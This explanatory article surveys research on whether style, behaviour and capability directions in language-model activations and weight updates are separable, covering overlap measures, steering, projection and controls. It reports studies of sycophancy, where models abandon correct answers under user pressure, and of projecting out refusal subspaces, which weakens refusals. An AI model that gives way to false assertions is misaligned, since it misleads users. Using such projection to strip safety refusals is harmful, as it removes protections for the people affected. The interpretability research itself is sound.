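# Whether style and behaviour directions in large language models occupy separable subspaces

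## What are style, behaviour and capability directions?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers, which researchers treat as points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that some properties of the model's output correspond to particular directions in that space. Moving a point along one of these directions can, for example, make a reply warmer or a refusal more likely. Style directions affect how the model words a reply, behaviour directions affect what it does, and capability directions affect what it can get right. Whether these directions are distinct inside the model is partly a question about geometry and partly one about cause and effect, and the two questions can have different answers.

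### Activations, weights and training

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is an influential description of how the layers pass information to one another. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer for one token. In the 17 models studied in *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), an activation has between 896 and 5,120 numbers.

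The layers read from and write to the stream through weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that training adjusts. Query and key matrices, which determine how much a token attends to earlier ones, read from the stream, and output matrices write to it. All of these matrices share the stream's coordinates, so *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) can compare a change in any of them with a direction in the activations.

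The stream has room for some separation. An attention head, one of the parallel units inside a layer, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to different parts of the space and never interact. But Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so the neurons cannot each have their own.

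The first stage of training produces a base model, which only continues text and can do so in the voice of almost any character. Post-training then teaches it to play one character, the assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as fine-tuning on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification. Subtracting the weights before a post-training stage from the weights after it gives the weight update, $\Delta W$, which is a second place to look for directions.

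### Directions and subspaces

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows what a direction is. Let one activation be $h=(2,1)$, and let the unit vector $u=(0.6,0.8)$ be a proposed warmth direction. The score of $h$ along $u$ is $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$. The part of $h$ that lies along $u$ is $2u=(1.2,1.6)$, and the rest is $(0.8,-0.6)$. Projecting out $u$ means keeping only $(0.8,-0.6)$. Steering means adding a multiple of $u$ to $h$. For example, $h+3u=(3.8,3.4)$ has a warmth score of 5.

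Suppose the same model also has a refusal direction $v$. If $v=(0.8,-0.6)$, which is at a right angle to $u$, the refusal score is 1 both before and after steering. If $v=(1,0)$, its cosine with $u$ is 0.6, and steering raises the refusal score from 2 to 3.8, even though it was not meant to affect refusal. A right angle keeps the score unchanged only at this layer. Later layers do more than add and rotate, and they can mix the components along the two directions, so the model might still refuse more or less often.

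One direction may not be enough to represent something as varied as tone. All the linear combinations of a small set of directions form a subspace, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it. Researchers compare two subspaces by measuring their overlap, which runs from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical), and comparing it with the overlap expected between randomly oriented subspaces.

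### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. Collect responses that show an attribute and responses that lack it, average the activations of each set, and subtract:

$$w=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}$$

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses it to find an altruism direction in Qwen 2.5-7B. A second language model rated each response for altruism from 0 to 100, and the study kept only pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. The direction is the vector from the other responses to the altruistic ones at layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers.

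The subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets. If the warm examples are also longer, the "warmth" direction also reflects length. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) guarded against a version of this problem in their search for a praise direction by varying the wording of the praise and adding phrases such as "perfectly adequate", which is worded like praise but doesn't express it.

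The other method needs no labels. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each made of two directions and a size, the singular value. Take four responses, in order warm arithmetic, warm geography, curt arithmetic and curt geography, with activations as rows:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\-4&1\\4&-1\\-4&-1\end{pmatrix}=8\,a_1(1,0)+2\,a_2(0,1)$$

Here $a_1$ is the column $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which separates arithmetic from geography, and $a_2$ is the column $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which separates warm from curt. Principal component analysis (PCA) is this same decomposition applied to activations after subtracting their average, which is already zero in this example. Each component's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of the squared singular values, which gives 64/68, or 94%, for topic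 and 4/68, or 6%, for warmth.

So the leading component is $(1,0)$, the topic. The difference of means between warm and curt is $(0,2)$, which lies entirely in the minor component, so an analyst who kept only the leading component would lose warmth altogether. Acharya and colleagues found something similar in real models. They measured variance in the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token. In 13 of 17 models, difference-of-means vectors for word-level concepts leaned towards the unembedding's low-variance directions more than random vectors did.

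PCA also depends on the units. Multiplying the second coordinate by ten makes warmth the leading component, with 86% of the variance, while the difference of means still runs from the curt average to the warm one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that PCA, unlike a difference of means, requires a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

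PCA and subtracting means can still give similar directions. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and ran PCA on the average activation for each role. Separately, they subtracted the mean of those role averages from the default assistant's mean activation. The first principal component and the difference vector had a cosine similarity above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. They recommend using the difference vector for other models, because the first component isn't guaranteed to represent the same thing in them.

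SVD can also split a weight update $\Delta W$ into components. Each component pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its singular value measures how strongly training connected the two.

### One answer, four categories

Suppose a user asks a model what 18 − 12 is. The model might reply only "6", or it might say that it is happy to help and that the answer is 6. These replies differ only in style. The model might instead refuse to do homework and give the answer only when the user asks again. Refusal is a behaviour, and its opposite is compliance in the sense of doing what the user asks. Or the model might answer 6, then agree that the answer is 5 when the user insists. This is also a behaviour, and it is compliance in the sense of giving way to pressure. Capability is whether the model can work out the answer at all.

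The last case shows why a wrong answer is poor evidence of missing skill. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of models' answers, and a user's false assertion changed 15–34%. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when strong reasoning models fail under such pressure, most often the written reasoning stays correct to the end but the final answer flips. To avoid mistaking ignorance for giving way to the user, Vennemeyer and colleagues test only on questions that the model answers correctly without pressure.

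Current frontier models can also differ in skill and firmness. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model stands by a correct solution to an engineering problem when a student doubts it. Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed 92.5% of the correct solutions but solved only 86.0% of the problems itself. Checking a solution may be easier than finding one, so this gap alone does not show that skill and firmness depend on separate mechanisms.

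These categories can overlap. Flattery, for example, can be a tone (calling the user brilliant) or a decision (agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5), and one reply can contain both. Using simple arithmetic and factual questions, Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise and agreement in Qwen3-30B, with cosine similarities below 0.2 at all layers. A single "sycophancy direction" may therefore blend a style with a behaviour.

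Scoring can also obscure these distinctions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) criticises tests that record only whether a model changed its answer, because a model that keeps its answer while apologising gets the same score as one that keeps it in a different manner. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that in models of up to 8 billion parameters, giving in to pushback and correcting a real mistake looked like one tendency when replies were cut short. When the models had room to reason, the two were distinct in both behaviour and activations.

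Training a model to change its tone can also change its behaviour. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned five models on them. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, except in the smallest model. These results measure the models' outputs, so they do not show whether warmth and agreement share a direction inside the models.

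### Where the expectation of separability came from

Two ideas made it natural to expect tidy divisions. The older one is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions. It goes back at least to research on word vectors in 2013. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three things people meant by it:

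- a concept corresponds to a one-dimensional subspace;
- a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can read the concept off;
- adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

Each sense suggests a different test of separability: whether two attributes are geometrically distinct, whether each can be read, or whether each can be changed independently. Engineers usually want to remove an attribute without reducing the model's skill, and none of these tests guarantees that this is possible.

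Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. Such concepts are orthogonal in their framework because they chose the inner product, the rule for measuring angles, to make them so. They also proved that training does not determine ordinary angles. A suitable pair of transformations, one on the final activations and one on the token vectors, changes the angles but leaves every predicted probability the same. Whether style and behaviour directions are at right angles in ordinary coordinates therefore has to be measured, and a right angle would not show independence without further argument. Yao and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a family of claims, each of which can be true without supporting the others.

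The other idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 chosen examples, and human judges rated its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. But the examples taught more than format, because thirteen of them showed partial or full refusals, and the trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts.

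Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by having a post-trained model write a reply and checking how the base model ranked each token. For Llama-2-7B, the token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and these were mostly what the paper calls stylistic tokens, such as greetings, connectives and list markers. The paper also counts "sorry" and "cannot" as stylistic. Token counts understate the effect of these words, because one "sorry" near the start can make the whole reply a refusal, and the base model is then only continuing a refusal that the post-trained model began.

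*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) later narrowed the claim by fine-tuning base models on growing numbers of examples and sorting the remaining mistakes. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving. With 1,000 examples each, a Llama-3 8B trained on the LIMA set solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and one trained on mathematics solved 46.5%. But an automated judge preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time, which suggests that style can be mistaken for skill. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

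Style can also help a model answer correctly. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates a part of post-training that mostly changes the style and structure of replies, and finds that replies that opened with "To find" and proceeded in steps reached correct answers more consistently.

The newest revision of the superficial alignment hypothesis drops the word "style" from the definition. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask how long a program must be, given the base model, to reach a chosen score. They count any prompt, training data or added weights as part of the program. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3, 4,358 bits were enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, where the base models they tested scored below 30%. On this account, Raghavendra and colleagues' finding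 does not refute the hypothesis, since a higher target may just need a longer program. The GSM8K result also implies that a small weight update could carry access to a skill, as well as style or behaviour, and that we can't tell which from its size.

### What hangs on the answer

If behaviours have their own directions, developers can correct one without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour. Lu and colleagues tried this by keeping activations within a normal range along the direction that marks the default assistant, and report fewer harmful or bizarre replies with no loss of capability. Movement along this direction also predicted when a model was slipping out of character during a conversation, so developers can use it for monitoring. This monitoring is less reliable if the direction also carries tone, because a change to a playful register could then trigger a false alarm.

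Whether style and refusal share directions matters more when a company later fine-tunes a model to its house style, because this changes the same weights that hold the safety training. If refusal occupied a known subspace that style did not use, the company could project that subspace out of its update and keep the new tone. If the two share directions, the projection would also remove some of the style the company wanted, while skipping the projection could weaken the refusals.

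## How is it decided whether two subspaces are separate?

Whether style and refusal are separate in a model depends on what "separate" means. Researchers use the word for at least four claims:

- a probe can read each attribute from the activations;
- the two attributes' subspaces differ geometrically;
- changing one attribute leaves the other alone;
- removing one attribute costs the model no capability.

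None of the first three guarantees the next. Suppose every warm reply in a dataset complies, every curt one refuses, and the activations of the two groups differ only along one line. A warmth probe and a compliance probe will then both be 100% accurate, even though they are the same direction.

Geometrically distinct directions can still affect each other. If a later layer triggers refusals only when the tone is cold, making the model warmer will reduce refusals, whatever the angle between the warmth and refusal directions.

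Even if changing warmth does not affect refusal, or the reverse, the model may use the same directions for something else. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) added a language direction to the activations of Qwen 3.5-2B. The model then reasoned in Chinese on 98% of 200 school science questions, but its accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%. Much of the loss came from formatting, since 26 replies had no valid final answer and 92.5% of the other 174 were correct. With stronger steering, every reply was in Chinese and none had a valid answer.

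### Principal angles and overlap

Two lines through the origin have one angle between them, but two planes have two. To find the first principal angle, take the vector in one subspace and the vector in the other that are closest in direction, and measure the angle between them. To find the next, repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the standard shortcut. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. Overlap is the average of their squares, as Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, define it:

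$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i=\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2$$

Here $k$ is the rank of the smaller subspace, and $\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix.

For example, let one plane contain axes 1 and 2, and the other contain axes 1 and 3. Then

$$A^\top B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosines are 1 and 0, the angles are 0° and 90°, and the overlap is $(1+0)/2=0.5$.

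Whether an overlap of 0.5 is high depends on the number of dimensions. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so in $d$ dimensions each entry of a random unit vector has an average square of $1/d$. The vector's projection onto a subspace of rank $k$ therefore has an average squared length of $k/d$, which is also the expected overlap between two random subspaces of rank $k$. For planes in 4 dimensions this is 2/4, so the 0.5 overlap of two planes that share an axis is exactly the average for random planes. In 4,096 dimensions the average is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, so an overlap of 0.5 is about 1,000 times what chance predicts. Sharma and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.0005 for random planes in Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions.

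Above-chance overlap is harder to see when it is expressed as angles. In a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) puts the mean principal angle between random low-rank subspaces at about 88.7°. Two planes whose principal angles are both 80° have an overlap of 0.03, about 60 times chance, even though they may sound almost perpendicular.

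The average also doesn't show how the overlap is distributed across directions. Two planes that share axis 1 and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, and so do two planes whose principal angles are both 45°. In the first case, a change along axis 2 of one plane stays entirely outside the other. In the second, every vector in one plane has half its squared length in the other, so any change within one plane lies partly in the other.

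### Containment

For subspaces of equal rank, the overlap is also the average share of one that lies inside the other. Two subspaces can therefore overlap far more than chance predicts and still lie mostly outside each other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.182 between rank-8 persona and style subspaces in a 5,120-dimensional space. The overlap expected by chance is 8/5,120, or about 0.0016. The reported overlap is more than 100 times that, yet 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace.

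When the ranks differ, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) normalises the overlap by the smaller rank, so an overlap of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger. The overlap expected by chance is then the larger rank divided by $d$, the dimension of the full space. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a random direction has an expected overlap of 2.4% with a rank-100 subspace and 50% with a rank-2,048 subspace, so finding a behaviour inside the style subspace is informative only if the style subspace is small.

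### Uneven activations

The $k/d$ baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and directions estimated from them tend to align with the high-variance ones. Suppose 90% of the variance is spread evenly over 10 of 4,096 dimensions. Two unrelated directions drawn from this distribution have an average squared cosine of about 0.08, more than 300 times the value when all directions are equally likely.

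For this reason, *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) treats a result as weak evidence if it beats only evenly spread random data. Its main baseline is random data with the same covariance as the real data. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) warns that this baseline can also fail. In Llama and Qwen models, a few dimensions can have such large activations that nearly all covariance-matched random directions align with them, and so seem to lie inside any subspace that has a component along them. The paper suggests dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, then recomputing both the directions and the baseline.

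### Steering and projecting out

Let $u$ be a unit vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. Steering and projecting out are

$$h_{\text{steer}}=h+\alpha u,\qquad h_{\text{proj}}=h-(u\cdot h)\,u$$

Projecting out a whole subspace with basis $B$ gives $h-BB^\top h$. Srivastav uses a variant that sets the score along $u$ to its average instead of zero. If warm replies score 7 and curt ones score 5, plain projection moves both to 0, while the variant moves both to 6. Both methods erase the difference, but plain projection moves the activation further from its usual range.

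Now let $v$ be the unit vector for a second attribute, and let $c=u\cdot v$ be the cosine between them. The scores along $v$ become

$$v\cdot h_{\text{steer}}=v\cdot h+\alpha c,\qquad v\cdot h_{\text{proj}}=v\cdot h-c\,(u\cdot h)$$

In the earlier warmth and refusal example, both scores start at 2 and the cosine is 0.6, so projecting out $u$ lowers the score along $v$ to $2-0.6\times2=0.8$. The change is the cosine times the score along $u$, so a small cosine can still produce a large change. If the cosine is 0.15 and the score along $u$ is 20, the score along $v$ falls by $0.15\times20=3$.

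One response is to steer with $v-cu$, which is $v$ without the part that lies along $u$. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tries this in a preliminary experiment with two directions, one for giving way to unsupported claims and one for changing an answer for good reason. Adding the new vector at a layer does not change the score along $u$ at that layer.

Later layers can still link orthogonal directions. Most current models rescale the activation before each layer processes it. Suppose an activation consists only of a refusal score of 8 and a warmth score of 6, along directions at right angles. Its length is 10, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the refusal score to 0.8. If steering raises warmth to 15, the length becomes 17 and the rescaled refusal score falls to 0.47. In a real model, the rest of the activation also adds to the length, which weakens this effect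 unless the steering is strong. A neuron can also link the two directions if it fires only when warmth and refusal together exceed a threshold, because the effect of each then depends on the other.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of interaction between orthogonal refusal directions. It proposes a stricter test, which two directions pass only if removing one does not change how strongly the other appears in the activations across layers.

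Sharma and colleagues compared the overlap between subspaces with the effects of removing them. They estimated subspaces for refusing five kinds of request, such as copyright violations and deception. They then projected out one subspace at a time and measured how much the model's preference for refusing the other kinds changed. Some pairs with low overlap had strong effects, and many effects were much stronger in one direction than the other. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the deception subspace greatly changed refusals of harmful requests, but removing the harmful-request subspace had little effect on refusals of deception. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this asymmetry.

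The low-overlap cases are harder to interpret because the team calculated overlap after removing a general comply-or-refuse signal, but intervened with subspaces that still contained it. Some of the strong effects may come from that signal rather than from interactions in later layers.

Orthogonality can still help with interventions. In a numerical example in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), they came closer to their intended effect when the features were closer to orthogonal.

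### When the contrasts share a signal

All of these calculations take the directions as given, but different estimation methods can give very different directions. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, studied six "functional metacognitive states", their term for internal variables that represent the model's situation, such as whether it is being tested, how much is at stake and how expert its audience is. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question in opposite framings. For example, they told the model in one prompt that its answer would be scored, and in the other they presented the question as a casual one from a friend.

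In Qwen3-235B, one principal component explained 96.1% of the variance among the six mean differences. Trained probes for the same states were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of at most 0.15. Li and colleagues attribute the dominant component to a shared signal that the prompt was modified, and argue that the probes capture what is specific to each state.

An invented example shows how both results can come from the same data. Suppose that being tested shifts the average activation by $(10,1,0)$ and high stakes shift it by $(10,0,1)$. The cosine between these two mean differences is 0.99. Suppose also that the first coordinate has a variance of 100 for unrelated reasons, while the others have a variance of 1. The best linear probes divide each coordinate of the shift by its variance, so they point along $(0.1,1,0)$ and $(0.1,0,1)$, with a cosine of 0.01. They differ from the mean differences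 because they favour the part of each shift that most reliably tells the classes apart. An engineer relying on the probes might call the two states separate, but projecting out the mean difference for being tested would remove almost all of the shift caused by high stakes.

The shared signal in the real data may not be the one the paper suggests. Both prompts in a pair include added framing, so the subtraction should cancel any signal that only marks the framing's presence. A consistent difference in formality or length between the prompts might remain. PCA also gives more weight to longer vectors, so one state with a much larger mean difference than the others could produce a dominant component by itself.

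The small cosines are weak evidence too. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe that distinguished requests for strict answers from open-ended ones was 50% accurate, which is chance. All the cosines in that model were still below 0.08, because probes that have learned nothing are also nearly orthogonal. The comparisons also use each probe's best layer, and an attribute's direction can change between layers. In Qwen3-235B, the best accuracies were all 100%, but every accuracy listed for that model is a multiple of one seventh, as it would be with only seven test examples.

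The study also shows that steering cannot always control an attribute that a probe can read. In Qwen3-30B, a probe identified the audience's expertise with 99% accuracy, but steering along its direction barely changed how technical the replies were. In a test on 16 questions, adding all six directions at once moved five of the six behaviour scores the expected way. If each score were equally likely to move either way, at least five would move as expected 11% of the time. The test also does not show whether changing one state affects the other five.

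### How stable is the estimate?

Mean differences and probes often give similar directions when the classes are easy to separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two directions for compassion in a Llama model, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more.

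In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested whether new examples would give the same direction. They split pairs of pleased and annoyed messages by topic into two halves and estimated a sentiment direction from each half. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, the average cosine was 0.858 between the two mean differences and 0.516 between the two probes. For Yoruba, the cosine between the mean differences was only 0.101, although a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of messages correctly. Information can therefore be readable even when the estimated direction is not reproducible enough for its angles with other directions to be useful.

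Noise in the estimated directions also makes attributes look more separate than they are. If repeated estimates of each direction have a cosine of 0.516 with each other, and their errors are independent, a true cosine of 0.6 between two directions will appear as about 0.31. Li and colleagues fitted each probe to about 320 examples in a space with a thousand or more dimensions, so noise may have made their cosines too small.

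A stable direction can still represent the wrong property. In one of Said and colleagues' settings, the sentiment directions agreed at 0.943 but had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared seven kinds of training prompt and found that they gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, which worked about equally well. A low cosine between a style direction and a behaviour direction can therefore show that they are separate only if it is clearly lower than the cosine between two independent estimates of the same attribute.

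### Controls and new prompts

Adding any large vector can disrupt a model, so Srivastav also tried random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. In one setting, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese when the language direction was added, compared with 2.7% for a random vector. Sharma and colleagues similarly projected out random planes, and the effects were 147 to 319 times smaller than those of projecting out the planes they had estimated.

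Random-vector controls show that the direction matters, but they do not test vectors that partly align with it, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the one under test. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested such vectors for an anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B, adjusting each vector's strength so that all of them disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts about equally. Random vectors had 26.5% of the real direction's effect on average, while vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real direction had 73%. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than random vectors without being the only one that carries the behaviour.

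A more demanding control keeps the examples but scrambles their labels. Luo and colleagues randomly swapped the positive and negative members of pairs and recomputed the direction 320 times. Four of the scrambled directions had a larger effect than the real one, so the real direction failed the test at the 1% level they had set in advance. But scrambling may leave much of the original direction in place. If most pairs differ along the same line, combining their differences with random signs still gives a vector near that line, in either direction. A quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one.

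*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports average effects near zero for label-shuffled controls. Positive and negative effects cancel in an average, so individual shuffled directions may still have worked well.

Researchers also need to test on prompts that they did not use to find the direction or choose the layer. Said and colleagues chose layers using ten topics and measured agreement on fifteen others. The new prompts also need to vary in form. Luo and colleagues tested anti-sycophancy directions in two models on 64 new facts, with one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. Steering improved both models' scores when the user was wrong, under both scoring methods. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, it also lowered the scores when the user was right. This suggests that the direction made the model more inclined to disagree rather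 than better at judging facts.

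## Where in the weights does post-training make its changes?

Post-training changes weights throughout a model. If the changes that altered its behaviour all pointed in a few directions, researchers might find a behaviour subspace from the weight update alone, without labelling any responses. Ruscio and Thompson compared the directions of updates with several subspaces of the residual stream. This kind of evidence is relevant only to whether directions are geometrically distinct.

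### Read and write matrices

Ruscio and Thompson sort the weight matrices into three groups. Query and key matrices read from the residual stream, and output matrices write to it. They call the third group internal reads, which consists of the value matrices and the first matrices of the feed-forward network, the main part of each layer besides attention. These matrices also read from the stream, but their results return to it only through an output matrix.

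The study compares the updates with three subspaces, each of rank 50:

- the input subspace, which contains the directions along which a layer's input activations vary most;
- the prediction subspace, which contains the directions that most strongly affect the token scores through the unembedding;
- the behavioural-change subspace, which contains the main directions of the difference between the post-trained and base models' final-layer activations on the same text.

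The relative subspace fraction (RSF) is the share of an update that lies in a subspace, divided by the share expected by chance. For a matrix that reads from the stream, it is

$$\text{RSF}=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\,\Pi\rVert_F^2\,/\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{k/d}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection matrix onto the subspace, $k$ is the subspace's rank and $d$ is the width of the stream. For a matrix that writes to the stream, $\Pi\,\Delta W$ replaces $\Delta W\,\Pi$. For example, suppose the update is the single row $(3,1,1,1)$ and the subspace is the first axis. The squared entries sum to 12, and the first axis accounts for 9 of that, or 75%. The share expected by chance is 25%, so the RSF is 3.

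An update with an RSF of 2 can still have only a small share of its squared norm in the subspace. In a model of width 4,096, a random update has $50/4096$, or 1.2%, of its squared norm in a rank-50 subspace, so an RSF of 2 means 2.4%.

### Fourteen post-trained models

Ruscio and Thompson measured 14 updates, each from a base model to a publicly released post-trained version. They used seven base models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Some of the post-trained versions had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies. Others had preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. The average RSFs were:

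| Matrices | Input subspace | Prediction subspace | Behavioural-change subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key (read) | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Output (write) | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Value and first feed-forward (internal read) | 1.36 | 1.06 | not reported |

Query and key updates scored higher in the input subspace than in the prediction subspace in all 14 comparisons, though their input scores ranged from 1.22 to 3.14. Updates to the output matrices scored close to random in the prediction subspace, from 1.03 to 1.21.

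The scores in the last column matter most for finding a behaviour subspace, and they are barely above chance. At width 4,096, an RSF of 1.11 means 1.35% of the update lies in the behavioural-change subspace, compared with 1.22% for a random update. The highest score in any comparison was 1.40. Looking only at the largest parts of an update is therefore unlikely to reveal the directions in which the model's activations changed.

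A behaviour subspace may still exist. The reference subspace comes from the final layer, while the updates come from all layers, and an attribute's direction can change from layer to layer. The reference subspace also comes, by default, from activations on Wikipedia text, which rarely prompts a model to refuse or flatter, so directions for those behaviours may be missing from the subspace.

RSF also doesn't measure the size of the activations that each part of an update acts on. Suppose one part has size 1 and acts on an input direction where activations typically score 20, while the rest has size 3 and acts on a direction where they score 1. The first part makes up only 10% of the update's squared size, but it changes the output by 20, compared with 3 for the rest. A small share of an update can therefore cause most of the change in behaviour. A change to a query matrix can also alter behaviour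 without any change to the output matrices, because it can make the model attend to a different token and pass on different information.

### Why read updates follow the activations

The high scores in the input subspace follow from how training computes its updates. A weight matrix turns an activation $a$ into $y=Wa$, so $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}a_j$. Let $\delta_i$ be the rate at which the training loss changes with $y_i$. Increasing $W_{ij}$ by a small amount increases $y_i$ by $a_j$ times that amount, so the loss changes with $W_{ij}$ at the rate $\delta_i a_j$. The rates for all the weights form a matrix, the outer product $\delta a^\top$. Adding these matrices over all tokens $t$ gives the gradient:

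$$\nabla_W L=\sum_t\delta_t a_t^\top$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient. To see how this affects the matrix's response to a unit input direction $q$, multiply the gradient by $q$:

$$(\nabla_W L)\,q=\sum_t\delta_t\,(a_t\cdot q)$$

If no activation has a component along $q$, the result is zero, and the response to $q$ stays the same. If the $\delta_t$ are unrelated to one another and to the activations, the cross terms average to zero, and the expected squared length of the result is $\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2(a_t\cdot q)^2$. This is proportional to the activations' average squared score along $q$. A direction with 30% of the activations' squared length then gets about 30% of the gradient's squared length. The loss affects only the $\delta_t$, so this holds for any training objective.

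The condition about the $\delta_t$ matters. Take two activations, $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which have 90% of their squared length on the first axis. If $\delta_1=(1,0)$ and $\delta_2=(0,1)$, the gradient also has 90% of its squared size there:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

But if $\delta_2=(-1,0)$, the two threes cancel, and the whole gradient lies on the second axis.

To test for this, Ruscio and Thompson paired each $\delta_t$ with the activation of a different token. The RSFs of the gradients hardly changed. In a small model they trained on ordinary text, for example, the RSF was 10.0 with the true pairs and 9.8 with the shuffled pairs. More than 90% of the tokens' contributions cancelled, but they cancelled about equally inside and outside the input subspace.

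The weight updates were less concentrated than the gradients. The optimiser, Adam, rescales the step for each weight separately, which spreads the update over more directions. This rescaling lowered the RSF from 10.0 to 5.9 in that training run, and from 7.6 to 3.1 in runs with supervised and preference training. The shape of a weight update therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on what the model learned.

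A matrix that writes to the stream has the stream's coordinates on its output side, so the $\delta_t$ determine the direction of its update. The $\delta_t$ depend on the objective and change during training. In the open model Pythia-410M, the overlap between their main directions and the prediction subspace was 0.053 at step 64 of pretraining, close to the 0.049 expected by chance. It peaked at 0.242 at step 1,000 and fell to 0.105 by the end. The RSF of the output matrices also fell, from 2.52 at step 1,000 to 1.30 at the end.

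### Does the pattern depend on the objective?

If the activations determine where read updates point, the pattern should also appear in training unrelated to making an assistant. Ruscio and Thompson first checked the last 15,000 steps of Pythia-410M's pretraining. Query and key updates had an RSF of 3.30 in the input subspace, higher than in any of the 14 post-trained models.

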